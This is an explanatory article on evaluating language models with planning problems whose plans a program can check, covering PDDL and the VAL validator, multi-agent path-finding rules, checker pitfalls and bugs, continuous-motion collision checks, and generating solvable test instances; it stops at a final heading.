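# Testing language models on planning problems whose answers can be checked by rules

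## Planning problems and why their answers can be checked

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal. The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Computer scientists have studied such problems since the early days of artificial intelligence and have written many search programs that solve them. More recently, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text and write their answers piece by piece. Planning problems suit this kind of test because, once the rules are exact, a short program called a *checker* can simulate the proposed plan and report whether it works, so nobody has to judge whether the answer looks sensible.

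### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a delivery firm has one truck and one package. There are three towns, A, B and C, with one road between A and B and another between B and C. The truck starts at A, and the package has to go from B to C.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the locations of the truck and the package. The truck can be in three places and the package in four (any of the towns, or on the truck), so there are twelve states. An *action* turns one state into another, and the firm has three kinds: drive to another town, load the package, and unload it. *Constraints* limit when an action is possible. The truck can only drive along a road, and it can only load a package that is in the same town. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the package is at C, wherever the truck ends up. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant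 to lead from the start to the goal, and an *instance* is one concrete problem, with its own map, starting positions and goal.

"Drive to B, load, drive to C, unload" is a *valid plan* because it breaks no rule and reaches the goal. "Drive to C, unload" fails at the first action because no road joins A and C. "Drive to B, drive to C" breaks no rule, but it is also invalid because it leaves the package behind.

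Now suppose the driver goes to B, returns to A, goes back to B and only then loads the package. This plan is still valid, but it has six actions. The shortest plan has four, since the truck has to drive two roads and the package has to be loaded and unloaded. Planning researchers call the search for any valid plan "satisficing" and the search for a best one "optimal". In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) chose satisficing planning as the more natural test for language models, which are not guaranteed to find the best answer. The choice also affects checking, because running through a plan once is enough to show that it is valid. Showing that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter plan, which is itself a search problem.

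### Many agents on one map

In planning problems with several vehicles, the main difficulty is often that they block each other. *Multi-agent path finding* (MAPF) isolates that difficulty. The task is to find routes for several agents on a shared map so that all of them reach their goals without colliding.

Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) set out the standard version of the problem in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. The map is a graph, a set of places with links between neighbours, and is very often a grid of cells. Each agent has its own start and goal. At every time step, each agent either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A plan is one sequence of moves and waits per agent. The usual collision rules forbid two agents to be in the same cell at the same time step or to swap cells in one step.

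This is a heavily simplified picture of traffic. *42+ Flavors of Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Kulich and colleagues, 2026) points out that it assumes all agents act in perfect synchrony, every action takes exactly one time step, and the map and all positions are fully known at all times. These assumptions would be unrealistic on a public road, but they are much more reasonable in an automated warehouse, where the owner can build the floor around the mobile robots that carry the goods and direct the whole fleet from one place. Warehouses are the best-known use of MAPF for that reason, though the survey also lists production lines, drone swarms, farm robots and characters in video games.

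Two common measures of a valid MAPF plan's quality are *makespan* and *sum of costs*. The makespan is the time step at which the last agent reaches its goal for good, and the sum of costs is the total of all agents' arrival times. If one robot arrives at step 4 and another at step 7, the makespan is 7 and the sum of costs is 11. The first robot could take until step 7 to arrive without changing the makespan, but each extra step would increase the sum of costs.

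### Why checking costs less than finding

A program checks a delivery plan by keeping a record of the current state. For each action, it tests the constraints and updates the record, and after the last action it compares the record with the goal. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan. Checking routes for many agents takes somewhat more work, because the program must also compare the agents with each other. For twenty robots over fifty time steps, it looks up 1,000 moves and makes 9,500 comparisons, since there are 190 pairs of robots to compare at each step. An ordinary laptop does this in well under a second.

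Finding a plan is harder than checking one, because the possibilities multiply. A robot on a grid has up to five options at each step (four neighbouring cells, or waiting), so twenty robots have up to 5²⁰ joint moves, about 95 trillion, for the first step alone. The delivery problem grows similarly, with about 3 × 10²⁸ states for ten towns, five trucks and twenty packages.

Large numbers like these don't prove that a problem is hard, though. If every pair of those ten towns has a road between them, it is easy to write a valid plan in which one truck drives to the first package, loads it, drives to its destination, unloads it, and then does the same for the other nineteen. That takes at most eighty actions. It is probably a bad plan, since four trucks stand idle and the fifth carries only one package at a time. Finding the best plan is the hard part.

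NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group. A fast method for this problem, or for any of tens of thousands of equivalent ones, would give a fast method for all of them. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

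Finding the best routes for many agents is NP-hard. Geft and Halperin (2022), in *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*, proved this for minimising total distance, even on two-dimensional grids, the usual model of a warehouse floor. Geft (2026), in *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees*, showed that total distance, makespan and sum of costs are all NP-hard to minimise even on a map made up only of dead-end corridors that meet at one junction.

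The 2026 proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a known NP-hard problem: given a list of demands of the form "this before that", some of which contradict each other, find the smallest number to drop so that some order satisfies the rest. Geft translates the list into items in stacks, where only the top item of a stack can move. Each demand becomes a pair of items that get in the way unless the moves happen in the right order. If all the demands are compatible, every item can reach its destination in one move. Each demand that has to be dropped requires exactly one extra move, because an item must first move to an empty stack. So a program that found the shortest rearrangement would also find the fewest demands to drop. Finally, Geft turns the stacks into dead-end corridors and the items into agents. Finding the best order for the agents to leave and enter the corridors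 is as hard as the original problem.

NP-hardness here applies to finding the best routes, in the worst case, as instances grow. Finding some solution is much easier, at least in the variant called pebble motion, where one agent at a time moves into an empty neighbouring cell. Methods that solve this variant in time polynomial in the map's size have existed since the 1980s, but the number of moves they produce can grow with the cube of the number of cells. A pebble motion solution is also a set of MAPF routes in which all other agents wait at each step. A test that accepts any valid plan therefore poses an easier problem than one that demands the shortest.

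No one has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026; Fortnow believes that no such methods exist and does not expect to see a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with an algorithm that solves a central NP-hard problem (satisfying a logical formula) in less than exponential time. This changes nothing for practical planning. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

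### PDDL and VAL

A checker for grid routes needs only a map and a few rules. For planning problems in general, researchers need a common way to write the rules down, and the standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A problem in PDDL has two parts. The domain file contains the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file lists the objects of one instance, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. In PDDL, the drive action of the delivery firm looks like this:

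```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - town)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for a particular truck and two particular towns. The *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the action can happen. Here, the truck must be at the first town, and a road must lead from there to the second. The *effects* are the changes the action makes. The truck is no longer at the first town and is now at the second, and everything else stays the same.

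Checking a plan in this form is mechanical. At the start, the list of facts includes `(at truck1 A)` and `(road A B)`. For the step `(drive truck1 A B)`, the checker finds both preconditions in the list, removes `(at truck1 A)` and adds `(at truck1 B)`. If the step were `(drive truck1 A C)` instead, the checker would not find `(road A C)` and would reject the plan, because a fact missing from the list counts as false. The checker needs no knowledge of trucks or roads, and it would work the same way if the action were called `xq7` instead of `drive`.

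The standard checker for PDDL plans is a program called VAL. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) defines a valid plan much as above, as one in which every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state satisfies the goal. The program also handles later extensions of the language, such as actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, like a battery's charge, and it can suggest repairs for a flawed plan.

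In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) explain that an automatic validator became possible once the field had agreed on what counts as a valid plan. The tool, VAL, then helped maintain that agreement. Few people read a formal definition in every detail, as Howey and colleagues remark, but anyone can run a doubtful plan through VAL to see whether it is valid.

### When a checker is wrong

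A checker is software, so it can have bugs. A *false accept* happens when the checker passes an invalid plan, and a *false reject* happens when it fails a valid one. False accepts raise a language model's test score, and false rejects lower it.

VAL has made both kinds of error, accepting incorrect plans and rejecting valid ones. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that it sometimes confused different facts. If an action required a relation P between the objects OA and OB, VAL also accepted P between O and AOB, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. They used this bug to construct examples in which VAL passed an incorrect plan. They also found that VAL rejected some valid plans containing an action with no preconditions. On 111 competition instances, VAL crashed. A crash doesn't show whether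 a plan is valid, but a test script that counts only explicit passes would record it as a failure.

The confused names and missing preconditions had not shown up on the competition problems that planning researchers normally use, so a checker's long record on familiar problems is weaker evidence than it seems. Abdulaziz and Lammich responded by writing their own validator and proving it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for machine-checked proofs. The proof does not cover the part that reads the files. This omission matters more for language models than for classical planners (the search programs that solve PDDL problems without a language model), because a language model writes its plan as free text, which a program has to read before the plan can be checked.

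Most questions people ask language models have no checker. Someone who asks for advice on reorganising a small firm's deliveries gets several paragraphs of prose, with no fixed list of actions to replay. Grading such open answers is called *free-form evaluation*, and it is done either by people or by another language model, called a *model grader*. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that a plan can read fluently and still break a rule about order, such as the rule that a user must log in before opening the data. They treat grading by a model with no known correct answer to compare against as one sign of a high risk of bias.

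### From planning competitions to language models

Rule-checked planning tests are much older than language models. Planning researchers held a competition for their programs in 1998, the year PDDL was first proposed as a shared language. The plan checker VAL came out of the third competition, where it checked several thousand plans. MAPF research took longer to settle on common terms. Papers used different definitions of a collision and different rules for agents that had arrived, often without stating them, until Stern and colleagues published shared definitions and a set of benchmark maps in 2019. The first tests of language models on planning problems followed in 2022, when PDDL and VAL were already available.

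## Checking a set of routes step by step

A program that checks multi-agent routes fits on one page. Most mistakes come from the wording of the rules, which still varies between published versions.

In this example, a corridor of four cells runs from (0,0) to (3,0), with a side bay at (1,1) where one agent can step aside. Agent A has to go from the left end to the right end, and agent B from right to left. Cells marked # are walls.

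```
       x=0  x=1  x=2  x=3
y=1     #    .    #    #
y=0     A    .    .    B
```

### The rules and the program

Let pᵢ(t) be the cell of agent i at time step t, sᵢ its start and gᵢ its goal. The map is W cells wide and H cells high, O is the set of obstacle cells, and T is the time step at which the longest route ends. The checker tests these rules in order, for all time steps t and all pairs of different agents i and j:

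1. Number of routes: the answer has exactly one route per agent, and no route is empty.
2. Start: pᵢ(0) = sᵢ.
3. Legal moves: if an agent goes from (x, y) to (x′, y′) in one step, then |x′ − x| + |y′ − y| ≤ 1. The sum is 0 for a wait, 1 for a move to a neighbouring cell and 2 for a diagonal move.
4. Map edge: every cell (x, y) on a route has 0 ≤ x < W and 0 ≤ y < H.
5. Obstacles: pᵢ(t) ∉ O.
6. Same-cell conflicts: pᵢ(t) ≠ pⱼ(t).
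7. Swap conflicts: pᵢ(t+1) = pⱼ(t) and pⱼ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) are never both true.
8. Goal reached and held: pᵢ(t) = gᵢ from the end of agent i's route until T.

The program checks for the map edge before it checks for obstacles because it can't look up a cell that doesn't exist. In some languages, trying to do so crashes the program. In Python, index −1 means the last element of a list, so a program without an edge check would look up (3,0) instead of (−1,0), find free floor there and accept a move off the map.

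If the model answers with directions instead of cells, the checker first has to translate them into cells, and published tests define "up" differently. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) uses GPT-4 prompts in which "up" leads from (0,2) to (0,3), so moving up increases the second coordinate. In *MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for teams of cooperating language models, a robot in row 0 cannot move up, so moving up decreases the row number. A checker that used the wrong convention would reject correct routes for running into walls.

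In pseudocode, the whole checker looks like this:

```
check(map, starts, goals, routes):
  if there is not exactly one non-empty route per agent: fail "count"
  T = last time step of the longest route
  for each agent i:
    if routes[i][0] ≠ starts[i]: fail "start"
    repeat the last cell of routes[i] until time step T
    for t = 0 to T:
      if t > 0 and the step from routes[i][t-1] is illegal: fail "move"
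      if routes[i][t] is outside the map: fail "edge"
      if routes[i][t] is an obstacle: fail "obstacle"
  for t = 0 to T:
    now = empty table
    for each agent i:
      if now has an entry for routes[i][t]: fail "same cell"
      now[routes[i][t]] = i
    if t > 0:
      for each agent i:
        j = before[routes[i][t]], if there is such an entry
        if j exists, j ≠ i and routes[j][t] = routes[i][t-1]: fail "swap"
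    before = now
  for each agent i:
    if routes[i][T] ≠ goals[i]: fail "goal"
  accept
```

The table `now` records the agent in each occupied cell. To find swaps, the program looks up which agent was in agent i's new cell one step earlier. If that agent is now in the cell that i came from, the two have swapped.

This version stops at the first violation. A checker that lists every violation, for instance to give the model feedback, must let a table entry hold several agents. After a same-cell conflict, two agents are in one cell, and a table with room for only one agent per cell would omit the other.

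### What checking costs

With the table, the program needs only one entry and one lookup per agent at each time step. Otherwise it would have to compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n agents at each step, and the work would grow with the square of the number of agents.

For twenty robots the difference hardly matters. But Chen and colleagues describe a typical warehouse as having around a thousand robots, with routes of up to a hundred time steps. Comparing all pairs there takes about 50 million tests for shared cells and as many again for swaps, while the table needs about 100,000 entries and 100,000 lookups. Tang, Koenig and Bıyık (2026), in *Judgelight*, give the same bound in general terms: checking moves, shared cells and swaps takes time proportional to the number of agents times the number of time steps. (This assumes that a lookup takes the same time however full the table is, which is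 roughly true of the usual hash tables.)

Checking is this fast only when the plan determines everything that will happen. *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2022) studies agents that may break down on the way, where the others carry backup routes in case they find a cell blocked. A valid solution has to work for every possible pattern of breakdowns. A program can quickly confirm that a given pattern ruins the plan, but showing that no such pattern exists is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

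### Two agents in a corridor

The corridor example shows why the swap rule matters. The table below gives three plans for the corridor: the direct routes, a repair in which A steps into the bay, and a slower repair that meets a stricter rule.

| Time step | Direct: A | Direct: B | Bay: A | Bay: B | Strict: A | Strict: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (3,0) | (0,0) | (3,0) | (0,0) | (3,0) |
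| 1 | (1,0) | (2,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) |
| 2 | (2,0) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,0) |
| 3 | (3,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| 4 | | | (2,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 5 | | | (3,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| 6 | | | | | (2,0) | (0,0) |
| 7 | | | | | (3,0) | (0,0) |

On the direct routes, A and B are never in the same cell at the same time step. But between steps 1 and 2, A moves from (1,0) to (2,0) while B moves from (2,0) to (1,0), so they would have to pass through each other. A checker without the swap rule accepts this plan, with a makespan of 3.

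In the repaired plan, A enters the bay at step 2, B passes, and A continues. B arrives at step 3 and A at step 5, so the makespan is 5 and the sum of costs is 8. No valid plan does better on either measure, because the agents can only get past each other if one uses the bay, which adds two moves to a three-move route.

Suppose both routes last exactly five time steps, including waits. Each agent then has 14 ways to get from its start to its goal: ten with two waits, and four with one step out of the way and back. That gives 196 pairs of routes. The agents never share a cell in 80 of these pairs, but they swap cells in 76 of those 80. A checker without the swap rule would therefore accept all 80 plans, although only 4 are valid.

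The literature names this rule inconsistently, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name. A swap is often called an "edge conflict", but Stern and colleagues use that term for two agents that traverse the same link in the same direction, and list the "swapping conflict" separately. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) uses "edge conflict" for movement in either the same or opposite directions. Two agents that traverse a link in the same direction share a cell before and after the move, so the same-cell rule already catches them. A programmer who implemented only the same-direction version, thinking it covered swaps, would add a rule that never changes a verdict.

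### After an agent arrives

Agents usually reach their goals at different times, so the rules must specify what happens to an agent after it arrives. Stern and colleagues describe two common assumptions: the agent stays at its goal and blocks that cell for other agents, or it disappears on arrival. Most MAPF research assumes that agents stay.

In the corridor, suppose that B's goal is (2,0) instead of (0,0), just one cell to the left of B's start. If agents disappear at their goals, B disappears at step 1, A walks straight through, and the makespan is 3. If agents stay at their goals, this plan fails at step 2, when A enters (2,0) while B is there. The shortest valid plan then has a makespan of 5. For example, A can wait in the bay while B goes past it to (0,0), and then both go right. B passes through its goal at step 1 and returns to it at step 5. Under the usual convention, B adds 5 to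 the sum of costs, because only the final arrival counts.

*MASTraceBench* has another rule, that a robot executes no further actions once it reaches its goal. Under that rule, this instance has no solution, because B's only possible move from (3,0) is onto its goal, where it stays between A and the cell that A has to reach.

The way a checker handles short routes can accidentally change the rule. A model that has brought B to its goal in one step may stop writing B's route there, while A's route continues. The checker should then extend B's route by repeating its last cell, as Tang and colleagues specify. If it compares the routes only up to the end of the shorter one, as Python's `zip` function does by default, it misses A's collision with B at step 2. The opposite mistake is to require all routes to have the same length, which rejects valid plans merely because the model left out the final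 waits.

The goal test has a strict and a loose version. Frenkel and Atzmon (2027), in *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning*, write the rules of MAPF and eight related problems as formulas in a temporal logic, where the two versions differ by one symbol. The strict version, "eventually always at the goal", requires the agent to arrive and stay. The loose version, "eventually at the goal", only requires a visit, so it accepts an agent that crosses its goal and ends up elsewhere. A program that looks for the goal cell anywhere in a route, instead of checking the last cell, implements the loose version.

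### Entering a cell that another agent has just left

In the five-step repair, B enters (1,0) in the same time step that A leaves it for the bay. None of the eight rules forbids this. But if A is a real robot and starts one step late, it is still in (1,0) when B arrives.

Some rule sets therefore forbid an agent i to enter a cell that another agent j occupied one step earlier, so pᵢ(t+1) ≠ pⱼ(t). Stern and colleagues call a breach of this rule a following conflict. Checking for it requires one small change to the pseudocode. The program already looks up who was in the new cell one step earlier, and it now fails the plan if it finds any agent other than i, without checking where that agent went.

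The rule raises the corridor's shortest makespan from 5 to 7. A can reach the bay at step 2 at the earliest. Cell (1,0) must then stay empty for one step, so B enters it at step 3 and moves on to (0,0) at step 4. A can return to (1,0) at step 5 and reach its goal at step 7. If B uses the bay instead, it gets there at step 3, A passes through (1,0) at step 4, and B can return at step 6 and finish at step 7. *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) has a similar example on a grid of two rows and four columns. Its four-step plan contains a swap, its five-step plan contains only a following conflict, and its six-step plan contains neither.

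A ban on following also rules out swaps and rotations, because in both, each agent enters a cell that another agent has just left. In a rotation, such as four agents in a two-by-two block all moving clockwise at once, no two agents need to swap. A checker that allows following but forbids rotations therefore can't find rotations by comparing pairs of agents. It has to trace a chain from an agent to the previous occupant of its new cell, then to the previous occupant of that agent's new cell, and so on until the chain ends or returns to the first agent.

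There is no single correct set of conflicts to forbid. According to Stern and colleagues, most work on search-based algorithms forbids swaps and allows following, while all work that treats MAPF as pebble motion forbids both. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), which deals with robots that may run late, requires "1-robust" plans that contain no following conflicts. The general version, k-robustness, keeps any two agents from using the same cell within k time steps of each other.

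Tests of language models also differ in what they count as a conflict. Chen and colleagues count only two agents in the same cell at the same time step, so their definition accepts the direct routes in the corridor. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), which builds safety filters for agents with limited sight, also counts only shared cells, "for simplicity". The prompt in *MASTraceBench* adds crossings, in which robots pass through each other, and collisions with robots that have already reached their goals. A checker that pads short routes correctly needs no separate rule for parked robots, since running into one is an ordinary same-cell conflict. Including the rule in the prompt may still help the model write the plan.

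| Rule set | What it forbids between agents | At the goal | Shortest makespan in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | shared cells | agent stays | 3 |
| *MASTraceBench* | shared cells, swaps | robot stops at first arrival | 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | shared cells, swaps | agent stays when its route ends | 5 |
| *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* | shared cells, swaps, following, rotations | agent stays | 7 |

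A test can use any of these rule sets, provided that the model and the checker get the same one. If the prompt mentions only shared cells but the checker also rejects swaps, the model loses points for breaking a rule it wasn't given. A plan that passes under the loosest rules may still be useless for physical robots, which cannot drive through each other.

### Continuous motion

Grid rules don't check where the agents are between time steps. For cars or drones that move continuously, the usual rule is that the distance between pᵢ(t) and pⱼ(t) must be at least a minimum d for every real number t from 0 to T. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, applied such a rule to routes that language models planned for two vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA. A trial failed if the vehicles came within 7 metres of each other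 at any time.

The obvious way to program this, computing the distance at regular intervals, can miss a violation. In the corridor swap, for example, if both agents move at constant speed, they are one cell apart at steps 1 and 2 but in the same place at step 1.5.

Checking at smaller intervals reduces the number of missed breaches but can still miss some. Suppose two cars approach each other at 10 metres per second each, on parallel lines 5 metres apart, and one starts 15 metres ahead of the other. The squared distance between them after t seconds is (20t − 15)² + 25. At 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds they are about 15.8, 7.1, 7.1 and 15.8 metres apart, so a checker that tests their positions every half second finds no breach of the 7-metre rule, even though they are 5 metres apart at 0.75 seconds.

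For simple motion, a formula avoids sampling altogether. Let P be the difference between the two starting positions and V the difference between the two velocities, both as vectors. While the velocities stay constant, the squared distance is

V²t² + 2(P·V)t + P²

which is smallest at t = −(P·V)/V². If that moment falls outside the stretch of motion in question, the smallest distance is at one of its ends, and if V is zero the distance never changes. The checker computes this minimum for each stretch and compares it with d². Walker and Sturtevant (2019), in *Collision Detection for Agents in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, use the same quadratic to find when two moving discs start and stop overlapping. With constant acceleration the equation has degree four, and the discs can overlap during two separate intervals, because their paths may curve.

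More complicated shapes and movements need other methods. A fast one draws a box around the area each agent crosses during a move and reports a collision if two boxes overlap. It can report collisions that never happen, since the agents may use the shared area at different times or cross different parts of it. Walker and Sturtevant advise against any method that can miss a collision, but they accept false alarms in some applications. That makes sense for a planner, which can pick another route. In a test of a language model, a false alarm marks a valid plan as wrong, so false alarms distort the score just as missed collisions do.

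Where sampling is unavoidable, a safety margin prevents missed violations. If two agents approach each other at no more than v metres per second and the samples are Δ seconds apart, every moment is within Δ/2 seconds of a sample, so the true distance is at most vΔ/2 below the distance at the nearest sample. Requiring a distance of at least d + vΔ/2 at each sample therefore guarantees at least d throughout. For the two cars and half-second samples, the margin is 5 metres, and the checker would correctly reject the plan. It would also reject a plan in which the cars pass at a permitted distance of 8 metres, so the interval has to be short enough to keep the margin small.

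*Multi-Agent Pathfinding with Continuous Time* (2019) relies on a detector that reports a collision exactly when there is one, and warns that such a detector is not trivial to build. Even with an exact formula, the rules need to state whether touching counts as a collision. Walker and Sturtevant do not count discs that only touch as overlapping, but a rule could equally forbid contact. The rules should also state a small tolerance in advance, because computers store most fractions only approximately, and a separation of exactly 7 metres may be computed as 6.9999999. *Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding in Continuous Time* (2025) discusses this rounding problem for continuous-time algorithms.

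### Testing the checker

Ordinary use did not expose VAL's errors, so a new checker needs deliberate tests, with plans whose correct verdict is known.

Valid plans can come from a conventional solver. One standard method is conflict-based search, which the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) works through on a small grid. Each agent first plans its own shortest route, ignoring the others. The program then looks for conflicts. For each one it finds, it considers new constraints on one agent or the other and plans again. The solver must use the same rules as the checker. If the solver allows following and the checker does not, the checker will reject many of the solver's plans. The checker should not reuse the solver's collision code, because both would then have the same bugs.

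Solver plans tend to be tidy, while a language model may produce a valid plan full of detours. A checker that has only seen efficient routes could still reject an agent that crosses its own goal and comes back. Tang and colleagues note that solvers based on machine learning often produce valid plans with needless back-and-forth movement, which makes them a good source of awkward examples. A tester can also alter valid plans in ways that keep them valid:

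- let all agents wait for one extra step at the same time
- renumber the agents, along with their starts and goals
- run the whole plan backwards, with starts and goals exchanged (for agents that stay at their goals)

For false accepts, the tester needs broken plans, each violating a single rule. If a plan breaks two rules, the checker may reject it for one of them and leave the other untested. The five-step repair of the corridor yields a full set:

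| Rule | Change to the valid plan |
|---|---|
| Number of routes | Delete B's route |
| Start | Make A's first cell (1,0) instead of (0,0) |
| Legal moves | Let A go diagonally from the bay to (2,0), then to (3,0) |
| Map edge | After B arrives, let it step to (−1,0) and back |
| Obstacles | After B arrives, let it step into the wall at (0,1) and back |
| Same-cell conflicts | Let A wait in (1,0) instead of visiting the bay |
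| Swap conflicts | Give both agents the direct routes |
| Goal reached | End A's route at (2,0) |
| Goal held | After B arrives, let it return to (1,0) and stay there |

The test should confirm which rule the checker reports as broken, since a program that rejects every plan would also reject all nine of these. It also helps to delete one rule from the checker at a time and rerun the tests. For example, if all tests still pass without the swap rule, none of them covers swaps.

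Violations at the beginning or end of a plan need their own tests, because loops often run one step short. In the example in *Where Paths Collide*, two agents never share a cell but swap places on their last move, so a program that skips the final step wrongly accepts the plan.

The last safeguard is a second checker, preferably written by another programmer and using another method, such as comparing all pairs of agents instead of using a table. Random plans are poor tests of whether the two checkers agree, because most fail an early rule and the later rules are never applied to them. On a tiny map, the checkers can test every possible plan. The corridor has 15,400 pairs of five-step routes that begin at the right cells and make only legal moves within the free cells, and both checkers should accept the same four pairs.

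Two programs can still apply the same wrong rule if both programmers worked from the same flawed text. Frenkel and Atzmon suggest that their formulas can serve as a solver-independent reference specification. Their definition of a conflict includes swaps, but their main formula for MAPF forbids only shared cells, so it accepts the direct routes in the corridor. They give the swap rule as a replacement for the same-cell formula. Used alone, the replacement would let two agents meet in a cell for a single time step, so a checker based on this specification must enforce both formulas.

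## Making test problems that are solvable, new and hard enough

Generating an instance for a route test takes five steps: choose a map, place the starts and goals, prove that a valid plan exists, store the best known plan for comparison, and discard the instance if it is trivial. Errors in these steps can distort scores as badly as a faulty checker can. Every model fails an unsolvable instance, and if the agents never meet, a model can pass without coordinating them.

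### Maps, starts and goals

A simple generator starts with an empty grid and blocks each cell with a fixed probability, say 20%. The blocked cells can split the grid into separate pieces, so the program finds the largest connected piece and places all agents there. No two agents may have the same start or the same goal.

Many researchers use ready-made maps instead. The standard source is MovingAI, a public collection of grids from video games, real cities and artificial layouts such as mazes. In *Tracking Progress in Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count 33 maps and more than 1.5 million instances in MovingAI's MAPF benchmark. There are so many instances because they are nested. Each map comes with 50 lists of start-goal pairs. Stern and colleagues propose that a tester use the first two pairs of a list as an instance with two agents, then the first three pairs,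 and so on until the solver fails. An instance with 41 agents therefore shares 40 of them with the one before it, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

Half of the lists pair starts and goals at random, which tends to produce long trips. The other half mix short and long trips evenly, according to the community website mapf.info. Stern and colleagues also describe two less common methods. Clustered placement puts all starts close together and all goals close together, which makes the agents compete for space. Designated placement takes starts and goals from fixed sets of cells, such as a warehouse's packing stations.

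In Sturtevant's files for the collection, (0,0) is the upper left corner, so moving down increases y, unlike in the corridor example above.

### Proving that a plan exists

A problem can be unsolvable even when its map is connected. If the corridor has no side bay, each agent can still reach its goal alone, but A and B can't get past each other, so no valid plan exists. If a test includes such a problem, every model is marked wrong on it, as happened with some River Crossing puzzles in a widely discussed 2025 test.

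Solvability also depends on the collision rules. In the 15-puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 board with one gap, and half of all arrangements cannot be reached. If the tiles could also rotate in closed rings, as agents can under many MAPF rules, every arrangement would be reachable. *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations* (Yu and Rus, 2012) gives a test for whether an instance with rotations is solvable, which runs in time proportional to the size of the map. Similarly fast tests exist for rules without rotations.

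A tester can instead run a solver. Any plan that the checker accepts, even an inefficient one, proves that the instance is solvable. If the solver runs out of time, the instance may or may not be solvable. Discarding all such instances removes some that are solvable but hard, so it is better to run the solvability test first and record the instances that pass it but that the solver fails to solve.

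### Conflict-based search

To tell how good a model's plan is, the tester needs an optimal plan to compare it with. The usual exact solver is *conflict-based search* (CBS), which Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, describe in full. It works as follows:

1. Find each agent's shortest route, ignoring all other agents. This set of routes is the first node of a search tree, and its cost is the sum of the arrival times.
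2. Take the cheapest unexamined node and look for a conflict. If there is none, return its routes as the answer.
3. If agents i and j are both in cell v at time step t, make two copies of the node. In one copy, ban i from v at step t. In the other, ban j.
4. In each copy, find a new shortest route for the agent with the new ban, update the cost, and return to step 2.

Swap conflicts work the same way, except that the ban applies to a move instead of a cell.

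In Sharon and colleagues' example, two mice each have a three-step route to a piece of cheese, and both routes pass through cell D at step 2. The first node therefore costs 6 and contains a conflict. In one copy, mouse 1 is not allowed in D at step 2, so it waits for one step and arrives at step 4. In the other copy, mouse 2 waits instead. Both copies cost 7. CBS examines one of them, finds no conflict and returns it.

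The proof that 7 is the minimum has three parts. A node's plan is never longer than any valid plan that obeys its bans, because each of its routes is the shortest one allowed and ignores the other agents. Splitting a node never loses a valid plan, because at most one mouse can be in D at step 2, so every valid plan obeys at least one of the two bans. CBS always examines the node with the shortest plan first, so when that node has no conflicts, none of the remaining nodes has a shorter plan. Every valid plan obeys the bans of one of these nodes, so no valid plan is shorter either.

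This guarantee can take a lot of search. In the corridor with the bay, the first node costs 6 and the best plan costs 8, so CBS must rule out every node that costs 6 or 7 before it finishes. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. In the corridor without the bay, CBS never stops, because each new ban leads to longer waits and new conflicts. Sharon and colleagues therefore recommend running Yu and Rus's test before CBS.

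CBS can also minimise makespan if the cost of a node is the latest arrival time instead of the sum. The tester should record which measure the solver used, since a plan that is best on one may not be best on the other. Either way, the plan is optimal only within the grid rules. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, found that allowing continuous time and diagonal or other angled moves lowered the best possible cost by an average of at least 17% on open maps and at least 5% on narrow ones.

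### When the best plan is unknown

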